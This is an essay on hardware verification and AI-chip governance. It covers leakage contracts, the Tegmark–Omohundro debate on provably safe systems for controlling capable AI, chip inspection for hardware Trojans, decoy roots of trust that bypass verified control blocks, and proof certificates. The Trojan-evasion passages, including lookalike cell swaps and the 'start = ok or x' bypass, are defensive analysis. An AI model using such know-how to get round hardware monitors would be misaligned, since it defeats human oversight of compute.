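The Ibex proof shows why a processor that has been proved correct can still leak secrets through timing. It compares the chip with its specification through a function called abs, which discards everything except the registers a programmer can see. Suppose a processor also has a bit in its cache that affects only its speed. Because abs discards this bit, the comparison succeeds however the designer sets it, even if it is a copy of one bit of a secret key. An attacker could then learn that bit of the key by measuring how long the processor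 takes.

Older timing attacks worked only if the victim program handled its secret carelessly, so authors of encryption software could guard against them by making the software run in constant time. That is not enough against attacks like Spectre, in which the attacker can supply both the program that causes the leak and the program that observes it, and can reach memory that no other program is using.

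An instruction-set specification doesn't mention time, so engineers can't derive timing rules from it. Kunz and Stoffel therefore want verification to start from a description of the threat. They classify threats by whether the cause is a design bug or a side channel, whether it lies in one core or across the chip, and whether it endangers confidentiality or integrity. That gives eight classes, and within each one someone still has to describe the attacker. One attacker may only run ordinary programs, another may control a block the designer licensed, and a third may be able to fire a laser at the chip, so a proof that covers only the first doesn't show that the chip is safe from the third.

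### Adding leaks to the specification

A hardware-software leakage contract is a specification that lists, for each instruction, what its execution may reveal. For example, a load might reveal its address and a branch might reveal which way it goes, while an addition reveals nothing. Let C(p, x) be the list of everything the contract allows program p to reveal when it starts in state x, and let H(p, x) be everything an attacker can observe on the real chip, such as the cycle in which each memory request appears. The chip satisfies the contract if, for every program p and every two starting states x and y,

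if C(p, x) = C(p, y), then H(p, x) = H(p, y).

This has the same form as the Sancus theorem. The chip designer proves it once for all programs. A programmer then shows that C(p, x) does not depend on the secret, for which they need the contract but not the RTL. Together, these results imply that the program does not leak the secret on that chip through anything included in H.

The multiplier that finishes early when an operand is zero violates a contract under which multiplication reveals nothing, but satisfies one under which multiplication reveals whether at least one operand is zero. Programmers who read the second contract know not to use that multiplier for secret weights. For a processor that guesses which instructions to execute next, the contract also has to list what wrongly guessed instructions reveal. A processor vulnerable to Spectre can satisfy such a contract, but writing a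 safe program for that processor is much harder.

Such contracts would list the leaks that Deutschmann and colleagues found on open cores, such as misaligned addresses for Ibex in its data-independent mode and stored values for SCARV. When lowRISC clarified Ibex's documentation, it in effect corrected a contract.

A leakage contract can also allow too much. If it lets every instruction reveal everything, every chip satisfies it. A buyer who hears that a chip satisfies a leakage contract should therefore read the contract to see what H includes. The proofs on these cores cover timing but not power consumption.

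### Unverified neighbors and faulty translations

Kunz and Stoffel warn that many security problems enter a chip when designers connect its components. For instance, the Ibex theorem would still be true on a chip whose accelerator accepted commands from any sender and could read the memory that Ibex was protecting. The designer would need another proof that covers the connections, and such proofs usually require a lot of computation.

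Errors in tools can make a proof apply to the wrong design. For example, Cryspen's tool hax translates programs from the language Rust into F*, a language for machine-checked proofs. Developers use it to verify implementations of two cryptographic standards, in partnership with Google. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of Cryspen's products, reported three classes of cases in which the translation does not match the Rust program. In these cases, the proof may be valid, but it is about the translation rather than the program people run. IBM's plan for a verified security monitor includes a similar translation, from Rust to the theorem prover Coq.

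Translating the design twice with independent tools reduces the risk that a translation error hides a bug. lowRISC has run the Ibex proof both on Jasper and on a set of free tools, so a bug would be missed only if both misread the RTL in a way that hid it. However, both runs presumably use the same compiler to translate the Sail specification, and an error in that compiler could go undetected in both.

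### The dispute over physical guarantees

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want proofs to cover physical devices as well. They call hardware provably compliant if it provably meets a formal specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only with the correct key and a GPU that runs only programs with a machine-checkable proof that they meet its safety rules. A GPU could also stop working outside a permitted area, or when a regulator stops sending it cryptographic tokens. An AI could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker. The checker can be very small, and one for the proof language Metamath takes 300 lines of Python.

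Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proving safety mathematically is the only way to control very capable AI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable enough AI may find that way.

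Every safe digital design has a proof of its safety, because the set of all its reachable states is an inductive invariant that contains no bad state. But users of a device need the converse, that a device with a proof is safe. This holds only if the proof's axioms are true of the device, so the axioms would have to describe its silicon, its power supply and everything an attacker might do to them.

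Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that much of this is missing. Their list of research problems includes bounding the error made when a physical system is treated as a computation and proving that a device detects every physically possible form of tampering. They also want sensors whose readings are provably reliable and chips designed so that an inspector can be confident of finding a hidden flaw.

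In a 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson argues that these gaps are fundamental. He says that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has produced a guarantee of this kind for any engineered system in the physical world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Their proof covered faults in the program, but it did not guarantee a safe landing or rule out a defective transistor in the lander's computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

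He expects AI to help find proofs, but thinks the harder work is building accurate models and measuring the world well enough to use them. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, one might have to simulate a human body for years. Even with a perfect proof, the owner of a machine would not know whether it was the machine the proof described. Finding out would take intensive and continuing inspection, with access to designs and source code that AI companies are unlikely to grant.

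Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark have more mundane properties in mind. For example, a DNA synthesizer could refuse any sequence that lacks a valid signature from a regulator, without judging whether the sequence is dangerous. Designers could build the machine from the start so that this refusal is provable. He accepts that proofs cannot prevent physical failures, but thinks designers can put reliable bounds on the probability of such failures, as they do for bridges.

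He also raised a difficult case himself, Rowhammer attacks, in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits in neighboring cells flip. No digital model of the memory predicts these flips. He wants a formal model of the electrical effect, so that software can provably avoid the access patterns that cause it. He concedes that for some time people will have to combine verified components in unproven ways, and that every unproven part will be a possible weakness.

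Sancus supports Dickson's warning about models, but not his view of where they fail. The mismatches in its circuit were digital and appeared in simulation. Proofs about the RTL could have exposed them, and a theorem prover would have rejected the false theorem. This favors Omohundro's remedy of more formal work, closer to the circuit. For digital logic, Dickson is also too pessimistic in expecting guarantees to cover only rough approximations of a system's behavior over short periods. The RTL describes a properly made chip exactly, cycle by cycle, as long as the transistors stay within their electrical limits, and an inductive invariant covers runs of any length.

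Spectre is a harder case for Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible, because a proof makes something impossible only for the kinds of attacker it describes. Before Spectre was public, a designer could have proved that a processor obeyed its instruction set and had no reason to suspect that the proof left anything out. Once it was public, researchers could formalize the missing requirement and prove it for some designs. Rowhammer involves the same difficulty at the electrical level. Faster proof search would not have solved either problem, since nobody had written down the requirement that needed to be proved.

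For AI chips, Omohundro and Dickson disagree less than they seem to. "Only approved firmware starts" is the kind of property Omohundro means, and proving it doesn't require simulating a human body. Dickson's point about matching the proof to the machine is harder to answer. Omohundro says that anyone who can check a chip's proof no longer has to trust the company that designed it. But a buyer can't learn from running a proof checker whether the specification and assumptions are the right ones, or whether the foundry manufactured the RTL that the proof is about.

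## Whether the manufactured chip matches the verified design

A proof about the RTL is evidence about a chip only if the netlist, the layout and the silicon all behave as the RTL does. Software can check the netlist and the layout, but someone has to examine the chip itself to check the silicon.

### From RTL to layout

An equivalence checker proves that the netlist behaves like the RTL, but usually only with the chip's test mode off. After synthesis, other tools add scan chains, wiring that links the registers so that a factory tester can load patterns into them and read out the results. In test mode, the scan chains make the netlist do things that the RTL doesn't, so engineers fix the test input at "off" before comparing the two. The proof therefore doesn't cover what the chip does if an attacker switches test mode on.

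To compare the layout with the netlist, a program reconstructs the circuit from the layout. It identifies a transistor wherever a strip of gate material crosses a doped region. It treats metal shapes as one wire if they touch or if a via, a vertical connection between layers, joins them. The program then checks that the reconstructed circuit has the same parts as the netlist, connected in the same way. Most of the parts are standard cells, ready-made layouts of single gates from the foundry or another supplier. Designers who can't see inside the cells have to trust that a cell the supplier labeled XOR computes XOR.

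A checker who has the RTL and the layout could also rerun the design tools to see whether they produce the same layout. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the tools may not give the same output twice, and that running them on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

| Step | How to check it | Who holds what |
|---|---|---|
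| RTL to netlist | Equivalence proof | The design house has both |
| Netlist to layout | Recover the circuit from the drawing and compare | The design house has both, sometimes without the insides of the cells |
| Layout to masks (the stencils for printing each layer) | Compare the shapes | The foundry has both, and the design house has the layout |
| Masks to silicon | Take chips apart and photograph them | The foundry has both, and the buyer has chips but usually no layout |

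Once the layout leaves the design house, someone can change the chip without the designer's knowledge. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single foundry employee with access to the files could replace a few cells, as could an intruder who tampered with the files in transit. The ordinary production line would then manufacture the altered design.

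### Taking a chip apart

To inspect a finished chip, a laboratory polishes or etches away one layer at a time and photographs each new surface with a scanning electron microscope. The microscope can resolve the smallest transistors but only images the surface. Software stitches the images together, traces the wires and recognizes the cells to recover a netlist, which an equivalence checker can compare with the verified one. If the images are good enough and the netlists match, the proof applies to that chip, but the inspection has destroyed it.

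Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, so stripping and imaging them one at a time takes a long time. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies of the chip in parallel, each down to a different layer, or scanning only the part that matters for security. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), good images of the contact layer, where the wiring meets the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

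The same paper explains why cheaper methods are not enough. Measurements of power consumption and similar signals typically reveal a Trojan only if it is at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth the size of the design. If that ratio held for a Blackwell GPU, which has 208 billion transistors, a Trojan of 20 million transistors could go undetected, enough for about 80 Ibex cores. Designers can add circuits that raise an alarm if the foundry changes something, but the foundry can alter those circuits too.

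### The Bochum experiment

The most informative public test of image comparison dates from 2023. Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues in Bochum examined four chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers). Team member Thorben Moos had designed the chips for a doctorate, so the team had both the silicon and the design files. They couldn't build Trojans into finished chips, so Moos changed the design files instead, which tests a comparison equally well. The analysts then searched for mismatches without knowing what Moos had changed or where.

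The team took several thousand images of the lowest layers and matched them to the files cell by cell. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they found 37 of 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. The three changes they missed were all on the 28 nm chip, among six places where Moos had swapped one logic cell for another.

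Puschner called the false-alarm rate very good, and it is for chips of this size. But one false alarm per 3,000 cells would be hard to manage on a chip with a billion cells, where people would have to check more than 300,000 false alarms. The images also have to be very clean, because on the 28 nm chip a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

Dorschel and colleagues, who reanalyzed the images with a new method, estimate that the analysis takes under three hours on a laptop for the 90 nm chip and about a day for the 28 nm chip, plus two to four hours of human review. Most of the expense comes from preparing and imaging the chip, which requires costly equipment and many hours of skilled work.

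### Gates that look the same

The Bochum team hoped that better microscopes, a clean room and machine learning would catch the changes it had missed. Dorschel and colleagues tested whether the images were the reason for the misses. They took 50 images of each type of cell and combined them to remove the noise and map the cell's vias. Then they compared all pairs of cells that had the same width but computed different functions, and scored each pair by the fraction of vias that matched.

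The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28 nm chip. Five pairs on the 28 nm chip had the maximum score of 1, as did one pair on the 90 nm chip and one on the 40 nm chip. Nearly all the lookalikes were opposites, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The cell library was part of the problem, because a sharper image of the same kind can't separate two cells whose vias are in exactly the same places.

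On the changes that Moos had planted, the new method missed nothing:

| Chip | Swaps missed, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Swaps missed, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 of 6 | 136 | 0 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0 of 6 | 6 | 0 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0 of 6 | 11 | 0 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 0 of 6 | 91 |

The perfect record in finding swaps depends on which swaps Moos happened to choose. An attacker who picked one of the identical pairs would have escaped. (The 5,000 false alarms on the 65 nm chip came from bright spots in the images that the software mistook for vias.)

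Swapping opposites can do serious harm. In the repaired debug lock described earlier, the port follows the rule

D' = (D or req) and not L'.

If a buffer replaces the inverter that computes "not L'", the rule becomes

D' = (D or req) and L'.

The debug port now opens only when the chip is locked. An engineer who tried the port on an unlocked chip would notice that it didn't work. A more careful attacker would preserve normal behavior until a rare trigger occurred, but that requires changing more cells. Dorschel and colleagues showed in design files, without manufacturing a chip, that swapping a few cells for lookalikes could disable a basic protection in Ibex.

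The remedy is for the designer to tell the synthesis tool not to use any cell that has an identical-looking opposite. An attacker can still take such a cell from the foundry's library, but it stands out because no cell in the design looks like it. Excluding nine cell types from the 28 nm version of Ibex increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power consumption by only 0.022%. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalikes to be more common on newer processes, and current AI chips are several generations past 28 nm.

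Even with a good library, these images cover only part of what a foundry could change. They show the cells but not the wiring above them or the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts. A foundry can change the doping without moving any visible shape. Special electron-microscope techniques can reveal some doping changes, but applying them evenly across a whole chip would be expensive.

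### Looking through the silicon

A buyer would prefer to inspect the chip they will use. X-rays from a particle accelerator can map the transistors without damage, but few laboratories have an accelerator, and strangers have to handle the chip on its way there and back. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) proposes a much cheaper method that works on a chip already soldered to its board.

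Silicon is opaque to visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometers. Ordinary camera sensors without an infrared-blocking filter respond weakly in that range. Huang shines infrared light through the back of the chip and photographs the reflection from the lowest metal layer. The signal is about a hundred times weaker than with visible light, so each exposure takes a few seconds. The back of the silicon has to be exposed, as it is in many phone chips and in flip-chip packages, where the chip sits face down.

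The wavelength limits the detail to about a micron, while a typical gate on a 28 nm chip is 0.8 microns tall. Huang can therefore count memory blocks and see the size of each area of logic, but can't read the circuit. By 2024 Huang had automated the process and could image a whole chip in minutes, according to bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*. The images are almost good enough to count every gate on a 130 nm chip. On a 22 nm chip, they limit the room for hidden logic to a couple of dozen extra flip-flops, which store one bit each.

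That limit becomes useful in combination with the scan chains. A tester loads a pattern into the registers, runs the logic for one tick and compares the result with the design. A Trojan could defeat this test by detecting it and supplying the right answers from an unmodified copy of the logic, but the copy would take up space. If the test is complicated enough that faking it would take hundreds of extra gates, and the infrared image rules out that many, then the Trojan can't evade both checks.

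Nobody has yet proved how many gates a fake would need to pass a given test, and Huang would like to use formal methods to find out. Manufacturers would also have to cooperate, because they usually keep the test patterns secret and often disable the scan chains before selling the chip. Huang has in mind small security chips made on older processes such as 22 or 28 nm. The gates on the most advanced chips are much smaller than a micron, which means that far more hidden logic would fit within the uncertainty.

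### How many chips to destroy

Since detailed inspection destroys the chip, a checker can only inspect a sample. Suppose a fraction f of the chips in a large delivery carries a malicious change, and the checker picks n of them at random. Each one is clean with probability 1 − f, so all n are clean with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one altered chip is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

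If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If 0.1% are altered, the checker needs about 3,000 chips for the same chance. In general, a 95% chance requires about 3/f chips, where f is the fraction altered. At $30,000 for an H100, the price Baker and colleagues use, 300 chips cost $9 million and 3,000 cost $90 million, excluding any laboratory work.

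The formula assumes that the laboratory always recognizes an altered chip. If it does so only with probability d, then fd replaces f. For the 2023 method on the 28 nm swaps, d was 1/2, so the sample has to be twice as large. This correction applies when misses are random, such as those that depend on where dust falls. If the attacker has swapped one cell for another that looks identical, d is 0 on every chip, and the laboratory would not find the change even if it destroyed the whole delivery.

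The fraction of chips altered, f, depends on how the attacker works. All chips printed from the same masks share any change to those masks, so f is 1, and inspecting a single chip well is enough to detect the change. To alter only some chips, an attacker needs a second set of masks, or has to replace or modify finished chips one by one. Keeping f small is therefore expensive, but a state might well pay for it.

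Sampling is nearly useless against an attack on one particular chip. If one chip in a batch of 100,000 is altered, a checker who destroys 3,000 chips in testing has a 3% chance of finding it. To reach 95%, the checker would have to destroy 95,000 chips, leaving only 5,000 for use.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think random inspection could seriously constrain cheating that requires many modified chips, such as hiding a large training run. But one modified chip inside a protected group of servers might be enough to steal the data those servers share. They add that there is no known way to prove that two advanced chips are identical, so even dozens of clean samples don't clear the rest. If 50 randomly chosen chips are clean, a checker can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of all the chips are altered.

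### Relying less on inspection

Another approach is to use an FPGA, so that the chip's maker doesn't know what to attack. An FPGA is a grid of mostly identical blocks, and the user decides what they do by loading a configuration file. Anyone can audit the file if its owner publishes it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that the regular structure might make physical irregularities easier to spot. The user can also switch between configurations that do the same thing in different ways, so a foundry that wants to steal a key can't know which block will hold it.

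FPGAs are slower and more expensive than chips made for one purpose, so they can't replace GPUs. Petrie and Aarne propose them for a small "guarantee processor" that monitors an accelerator and checks that its owner follows agreed rules. Huang already uses an FPGA in a device that stores passwords, and he developed infrared inspection partly because FPGAs are expensive.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying the guarantee processor from three manufacturers, running the same instructions on all three and accepting the majority result. If each manufacturer has a 1% chance of having planted a backdoor, and they act independently, the chance that at least two have done so is only about 0.03%. But their independence is doubtful if they use the same design tools or license the same blocks. The circuit that counts the votes also has to be verified. Voting doesn't protect secrets, because any one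 of the three processors could leak a key while always voting correctly. Petrie and Aarne mention sabotage as another risk, since a single compromised processor might be able to stop the accelerator from working.

The comparison is harder for the accelerators themselves because two untampered chips of different makes or generations can round the same sum differently. If a checker ignores small differences, an attacker could hide something in them. A model of each chip's arithmetic, such as the ones Khattak and Mikaitis built, would help because a checker could use it to work out exactly what an untampered chip should return.

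A checker could also watch the chips being made. Harack and colleagues expect strong resistance, because the leading foundries and designers owe part of their lead to trade secrets that an observer might learn. They think mutual supervision could work if someone developed a way to protect those secrets, but nobody has done so for the most advanced processes. Two countries could agree to use simpler chips that are easier to inspect, but these would be much slower. Ordinary precautions against tampering are much easier to introduce. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers sign the files they send, that foundries restrict access to them, and that both keep records of every change.

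### A verified block can be a decoy

Inspectors could confirm that every cell and wire in a chip's formally verified root of trust matches the published layout and still not know whether it controls anything. Baker and colleagues warn that an open-source root of trust might be a decoy, while circuitry elsewhere on the chip has the actual control.

In the firmware example from earlier, the processor may start only when the register ok is 1, which the proof allows only for validly signed firmware. Now suppose the designer connects the processor's start wire as follows:

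start = ok or x,

where x comes from an undocumented block. The root of trust is genuine and its proof is still correct, but the processor will start with any firmware whenever x is 1.

To rule this out, a checker has to prove that `start` is never 1 while `ok` is 0, whatever the rest of the chip does. A model checker can do this by letting every signal from outside the root of trust take any value at every tick. The proof succeeds immediately for `start = ok`, but for `start = ok or x` the tool returns a counterexample in which `x` is 1. The checker also has to show that no other block can write to the firmware memory after the check, and that no other key can sign the chip's attestation reports.

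All of this depends on wires outside the verified block, so scanning only the root of trust would save a lot of time but would not be enough. Inspectors also have to follow the wires from the root of trust to whatever those wires control. Infrared images can't show these connections, and the Bochum images of the lowest layers don't either.

Petrie and Aarne propose putting the guarantee processor where the accelerator can't operate without it. In one of their designs, all data entering or leaving the accelerator pass through the processor's own memory, which could be in the network card. Inspectors then don't have to trust the accelerator's internal wiring. They have to confirm that the accelerator has no other connection to the outside, which is easier to see on a circuit board than inside a chip, and make sure that nobody adds a cable later.

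### Defects and ageing

A chip can also differ from its design because of a manufacturing defect or wear. RTL proofs assume that every signal arrives before the next clock tick. Transistors slow down with use, so a signal that barely arrived in time when the chip was new may arrive too late a few years later. If it does, the register stores the wrong bit and the chip no longer behaves like the RTL, although the theorem about the RTL is still true.

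Factory tests catch most defective chips, but some faults appear only at certain temperatures or voltages, or with particular data. These faults may produce a wrong answer without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reports that Google found a few such processor cores per several thousand machines. A 2023 study of more than a million processors at Alibaba found such faults in about 3.6 of every 10,000.

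These figures are for central processors, and the rate for GPUs may differ. If it is the same, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would contain three or four faulty ones on average, and the chance of having none would be under 3%. Meta has published some direct evidence from training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, the company counted 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed six of them to silent data corruption, a count that excludes any errors nobody noticed.

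Inspecting a sample of chips wouldn't help much. At a fault rate of 3.6 in 10,000, a checker would have to destroy more than 8,000 chips to have a 95% chance of including a faulty one, and a slow transistor may look normal under a microscope. Operators instead run test programs regularly and repeat some of their computations. This works better against defects than against Trojans, because a defect isn't designed to avoid detection, and a second chip of the same model will rarely have the same one. The repeat has to run on different hardware, however. Hochschild and colleagues describe a core that made the same mistake when encrypting data as when decrypting them, so the data came back intact and passed every check on that core, but decrypting them on any other core produced gibberish.

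## What shows that a verification was carried out

Comparing a chip with its verified design is useful only if someone actually verified the design. Buyers usually have to rely on someone's claim that this was done, and the claim can be misleading even when it is made honestly. The best-documented example is Viper, the British microprocessor whose proofs Cohn worked on.

### The Viper dispute

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a research station of Britain's Ministry of Defence, designed the Viper microprocessor in the mid-1980s for systems in which a computer error could kill people. In 1987 two of the designers wrote that they had used formal methods "to prove that the gate-level realisations conform to this top-level specification". An advertisement the next year described Viper as the first commercially available microprocessor with a formal specification and a proof that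 the chip conformed to it. In April 1988 a defence minister expected the ministry to use Viper in critical equipment from the early 1990s, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament.

NASA commissioned Computational Logic, a Texas company, to review these claims. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, explain that RSRE had described the processor at four levels. The top level gives the effect of each instruction. The major-state level splits an instruction into phases such as fetching and reading memory. The block level shows the main units and what passes between them, and the lowest level is the netlist. A proof that the gates carry out the instruction set has to connect the top level to the netlist without a gap.

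| Connection | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major states | Hand proof by RSRE | Invalid, because the major-state description contained errors |
| Top level to corrected major states | Cohn's first machine-checked proof | Complete, but the later work bypassed this level |
| Top level to blocks | Cohn's second machine-checked proof | Unfinished |
| Blocks to netlist | Simulation with more than 6,000 patterns | No proof that the patterns cover every case |

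Cohn's first proof took six months and more than a million elementary inferences, but it established little about arithmetic. As Cohn noted, both descriptions contained the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not depend on what that expression meant. In the second proof, Cohn derived what the block model does for each instruction but did not prove that the results match the top level. Instead, the designers read the results and found no obvious errors.

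RSRE checked the netlist with a method called intelligent exhaustion. An AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever the other input is, so a simulator that allows "unknown" as a value can cover both values of the other input with one pattern. If the patterns together cover all inputs, the simulation amounts to a proof. But the carry output of an n-bit adder needs on the order of 2^(n+2) patterns, which is 64 for 4 bits and about 17 billion for 32. RSRE therefore simulated the 32-bit arithmetic unit as eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering judgment to conclude that the slices worked together. RSRE published the method but not the analyses, and the manufacturers kept the netlists secret, so outsiders could not repeat this step.

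Brock and Hunt concluded in their review that Viper had not been formally verified. Hunt had verified a competing research processor, and the review repeatedly compares Viper unfavorably with that processor's successor. However, Cohn, who worked on the project, had reached a similar conclusion, and Viper's project leader, John Kershaw, conceded in the review's foreword that the proof was incomplete. *VIPER project*, a summary in NASA's archive, also describes the result as a partial proof. Kershaw was still confident that the design was correct, based on informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips. RSRE had also repeated the low-level check with a better tool in 1989, covering everything in the newest version except some comparators.

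By then companies had made plans that depended on the stronger claim. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, passed on a *Computer Weekly* article about Teknis, an Australian company that was building a railway signaling system around Viper. Teknis was threatening to sue the ministry and Charter Technologies, the commercial licensee, for misrepresentation. Charter said it had not seen Cohn's critical report until mid-1989, a year after RSRE received it. The ministry said the matter was one of interpretation.

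Charter then sued the ministry. In May 1991, a defence minister told Parliament that there was "debate among theoreticians" about whether Viper was proved in a formal mathematical sense (Hansard, 1991). The minister added that nobody had found an error in the design, that the ministry was not using Viper in any safety-critical system it controlled, and that further comment would be inappropriate during legal proceedings. Charter was in liquidation by late June and the case never came to trial, so no court ruled on what a seller promises by calling a chip "proved".

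The ministry and its critics agreed on most of the facts. The ministry meant that RSRE had worked from a formal specification and used the best methods available, whereas Brock and Hunt wanted machine-checked proofs connecting every level. Readers of the advertisement could not have told which kind of verification it was offering.

### Five kinds of evidence

Mathematicians agree on what they must show each other to establish a theorem. Cohn noted that no such standard existed for a proof completed by a machine. A designer today can offer several kinds of evidence, which differ in what they reveal and how much trust they still require.

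| Evidence | What a checker can confirm | What the designer must disclose | Whom the checker still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | That the company made the claim | Only the claim | The company |
| Tool report | Which results the company reports, and under which assumptions | Properties, assumptions and results | The company and the tool vendor |
| Signed review | That a named reviewer accepted the evidence | Design and proof, to the reviewer only | The reviewer, and usually the tool vendor |
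| Scripts that can be rerun | That the tool gives these results on this RTL | RTL, properties, assumptions and scripts | The tool vendor |
| Proof certificate | That this model of the circuit has this property | The model, property, assumptions and certificate | A small checking program, and whoever translated the RTL |

Company statements have not changed much since Viper. Darbari's company, Axiomise (2026), promises "mathematically proven results that ensure no bug is missed" in a press release about its work on a test chip by the processor designer Akeana, but the release lists neither the properties nor the assumptions. Many of Darbari's own checks of Ibex failed once he dropped a single assumption, which shows how much the assumptions can matter.

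A tool report can supply that list, but the report may come from an older version of the design, and the tool may be wrong. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay on using AI to secure software, describes an informal test in which an AI model searched five verification tools for soundness bugs, which are faults that let a tool accept a false statement. The test found confirmed bugs in four of them, including the SMT solver Z3 and the theorem prover Rocq (formerly called Coq), but none in ACL2, the prover used for AMD's division proof.

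Reviewers can look for problems that no tool would report. Brock and Hunt read the technical papers and interviewed the designers and the Cambridge team. They noticed, for example, that Viper's specification never connected its addition of 32-bit words to the addition of signed integers, so a programmer couldn't use it to prove that a program adds two signed integers correctly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a reviewer some things to look for: sound proofs, qualified tools, a model that corresponds to the real system, traceable assumptions and coverage of the critical properties. But someone who reads only the signed conclusion has to trust the reviewer's competence and independence.

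Proof scripts let a checker rerun a verification instead of relying only on a report of it. Anyone can rerun lowRISC's Ibex proof with free tools, or remove an assumption and see what fails. If the scripts need a commercial tool, the checker has to buy a license and trust the vendor.

The US Department of War is working out which of these things to ask for. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026) presents a draft scale of five deliverables that the department could require from contractors. The first is an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture, the second describes all valid inputs at every interface, and the third is a certificate that the software cannot corrupt memory. Only the fourth and fifth require proofs of stated properties, and the fifth also requires a full specification with proofs of security against defined attackers. The scale is mainly about software,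 although the Senate committee that asked for the strategy also mentioned hardware. Shull still lists the evidence the government would need as an open question.

### Certificates for SAT results

When a solver finds a fault, the failing run is the evidence, and anyone with the design can replay it. But if the solver reports that no fault exists, a checker needs another way to confirm the result. One way is to have the solver write every resolution step to a file, as in the ten-line refutation that showed an AND gate and its replacement to be equivalent, but for real circuits the file becomes very long.

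Solvers therefore usually write a shorter format called DRAT, which lists the clauses they learned and leaves out the steps between them. To check a clause, the checking program assumes it is false and follows the immediate consequences. If it reaches a contradiction, the clause must be true. The ten resolution steps then shrink to three lines:

1. a
2. b
3. (the empty clause)

To check the first line, the program assumes that a is 0. The original clause "a or not c" then forces c to be 0, and "a or not d" forces d to be 0. But the outputs c and d are assumed to differ, so "c or d" requires one of them to be 1. This contradiction means a must be 1. The same argument with "b or not c" and "b or not d" shows that b must be 1. With both inputs at 1, the two gates force c and d to be 1, which violates "not c or not d". The program has now reached the empty clause, so it accepts the proof.

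The D in DRAT stands for deletion, because the file also records which clauses the solver no longer needs, so that the checking program can discard them too. RAT refers to a rule that permits certain clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones but can't make a solvable formula unsolvable. For example, a solver may introduce a new variable x as a name for "a and b". The clauses that define x don't follow from the old formula, but any solution of that formula still works once x is given the right value. Such names can make a proof much shorter.

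Checking a DRAT file can take about as long as finding the proof, because the checking program has to reconstruct the omitted steps. A related format, LRAT, adds hints that list the clauses needed for each line. This makes the file larger, but the checking program can be simple enough that engineers have formally verified some versions of it. Size remains a problem for the hardest formulas. The full record of a 2016 computer proof about Pythagorean triples took up about 200 terabytes.

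### Certificates for model checking

A SAT certificate covers one formula, whereas a model checker makes a claim about runs of every length. Its natural certificate is an inductive invariant. For the three-bit counter that goes from 0 to 3 and back to 0, the property was that it never holds 5, and the invariant was that its leftmost bit is 0. A checker who receives this invariant puts three questions to a solver:

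- Can the leftmost bit be 1 after reset?
- Can one tick change the leftmost bit from 0 to 1?
- Can the counter hold 5 while its leftmost bit is 0?

The answer to each is no, and each answer can come with its own DRAT or LRAT file. The check doesn't depend on how anyone found the invariant or on whether the model checker that found it is reliable. If the supplier had sent "the counter never holds 5" as the invariant, the check would have failed, because a tick from the unreachable state 4 leads to 5. A bad certificate can't make a false property look proved, though it can make a true one look unproved.

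A proof by k-induction needs a little more, because it refers to several states in a row. The supplier can send an enlarged circuit with extra registers that store earlier states. For the counter, one extra register holds the previous value, and a flag marks the first tick, when there is no previous value. The invariant is that neither value is 5 and that the current value follows from the previous one. One-step induction on the enlarged circuit can then replace two-step induction on the original.

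In the Hardware Model Checking Competition, research groups run their programs on a shared set of circuits. The competition made certificates compulsory in 2024. A program that reports a property as true must supply a witness circuit of the kind just described. Separate software uses a SAT solver to confirm that the witness imitates the original circuit, that its invariant is inductive, and that the invariant implies the property. If the property is false, the program supplies a failing run and a simulator replays it. The organizers found that the certificates were compact and that checking them added very little time. The winning program also outperformed the best earlier model checker, which produced no certificates.

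These certificates cover a file of logic gates, but most designers write RTL. A checker who accepts the designer's gate file has to trust the designer's translation, so it is safer for the checker to translate the RTL independently. An invariant can also reveal a good deal about how a circuit works, so designers who want to keep the circuit secret need a cryptographic method such as the one by Shen, Huang and Jin.

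### Shipping a proof with the design

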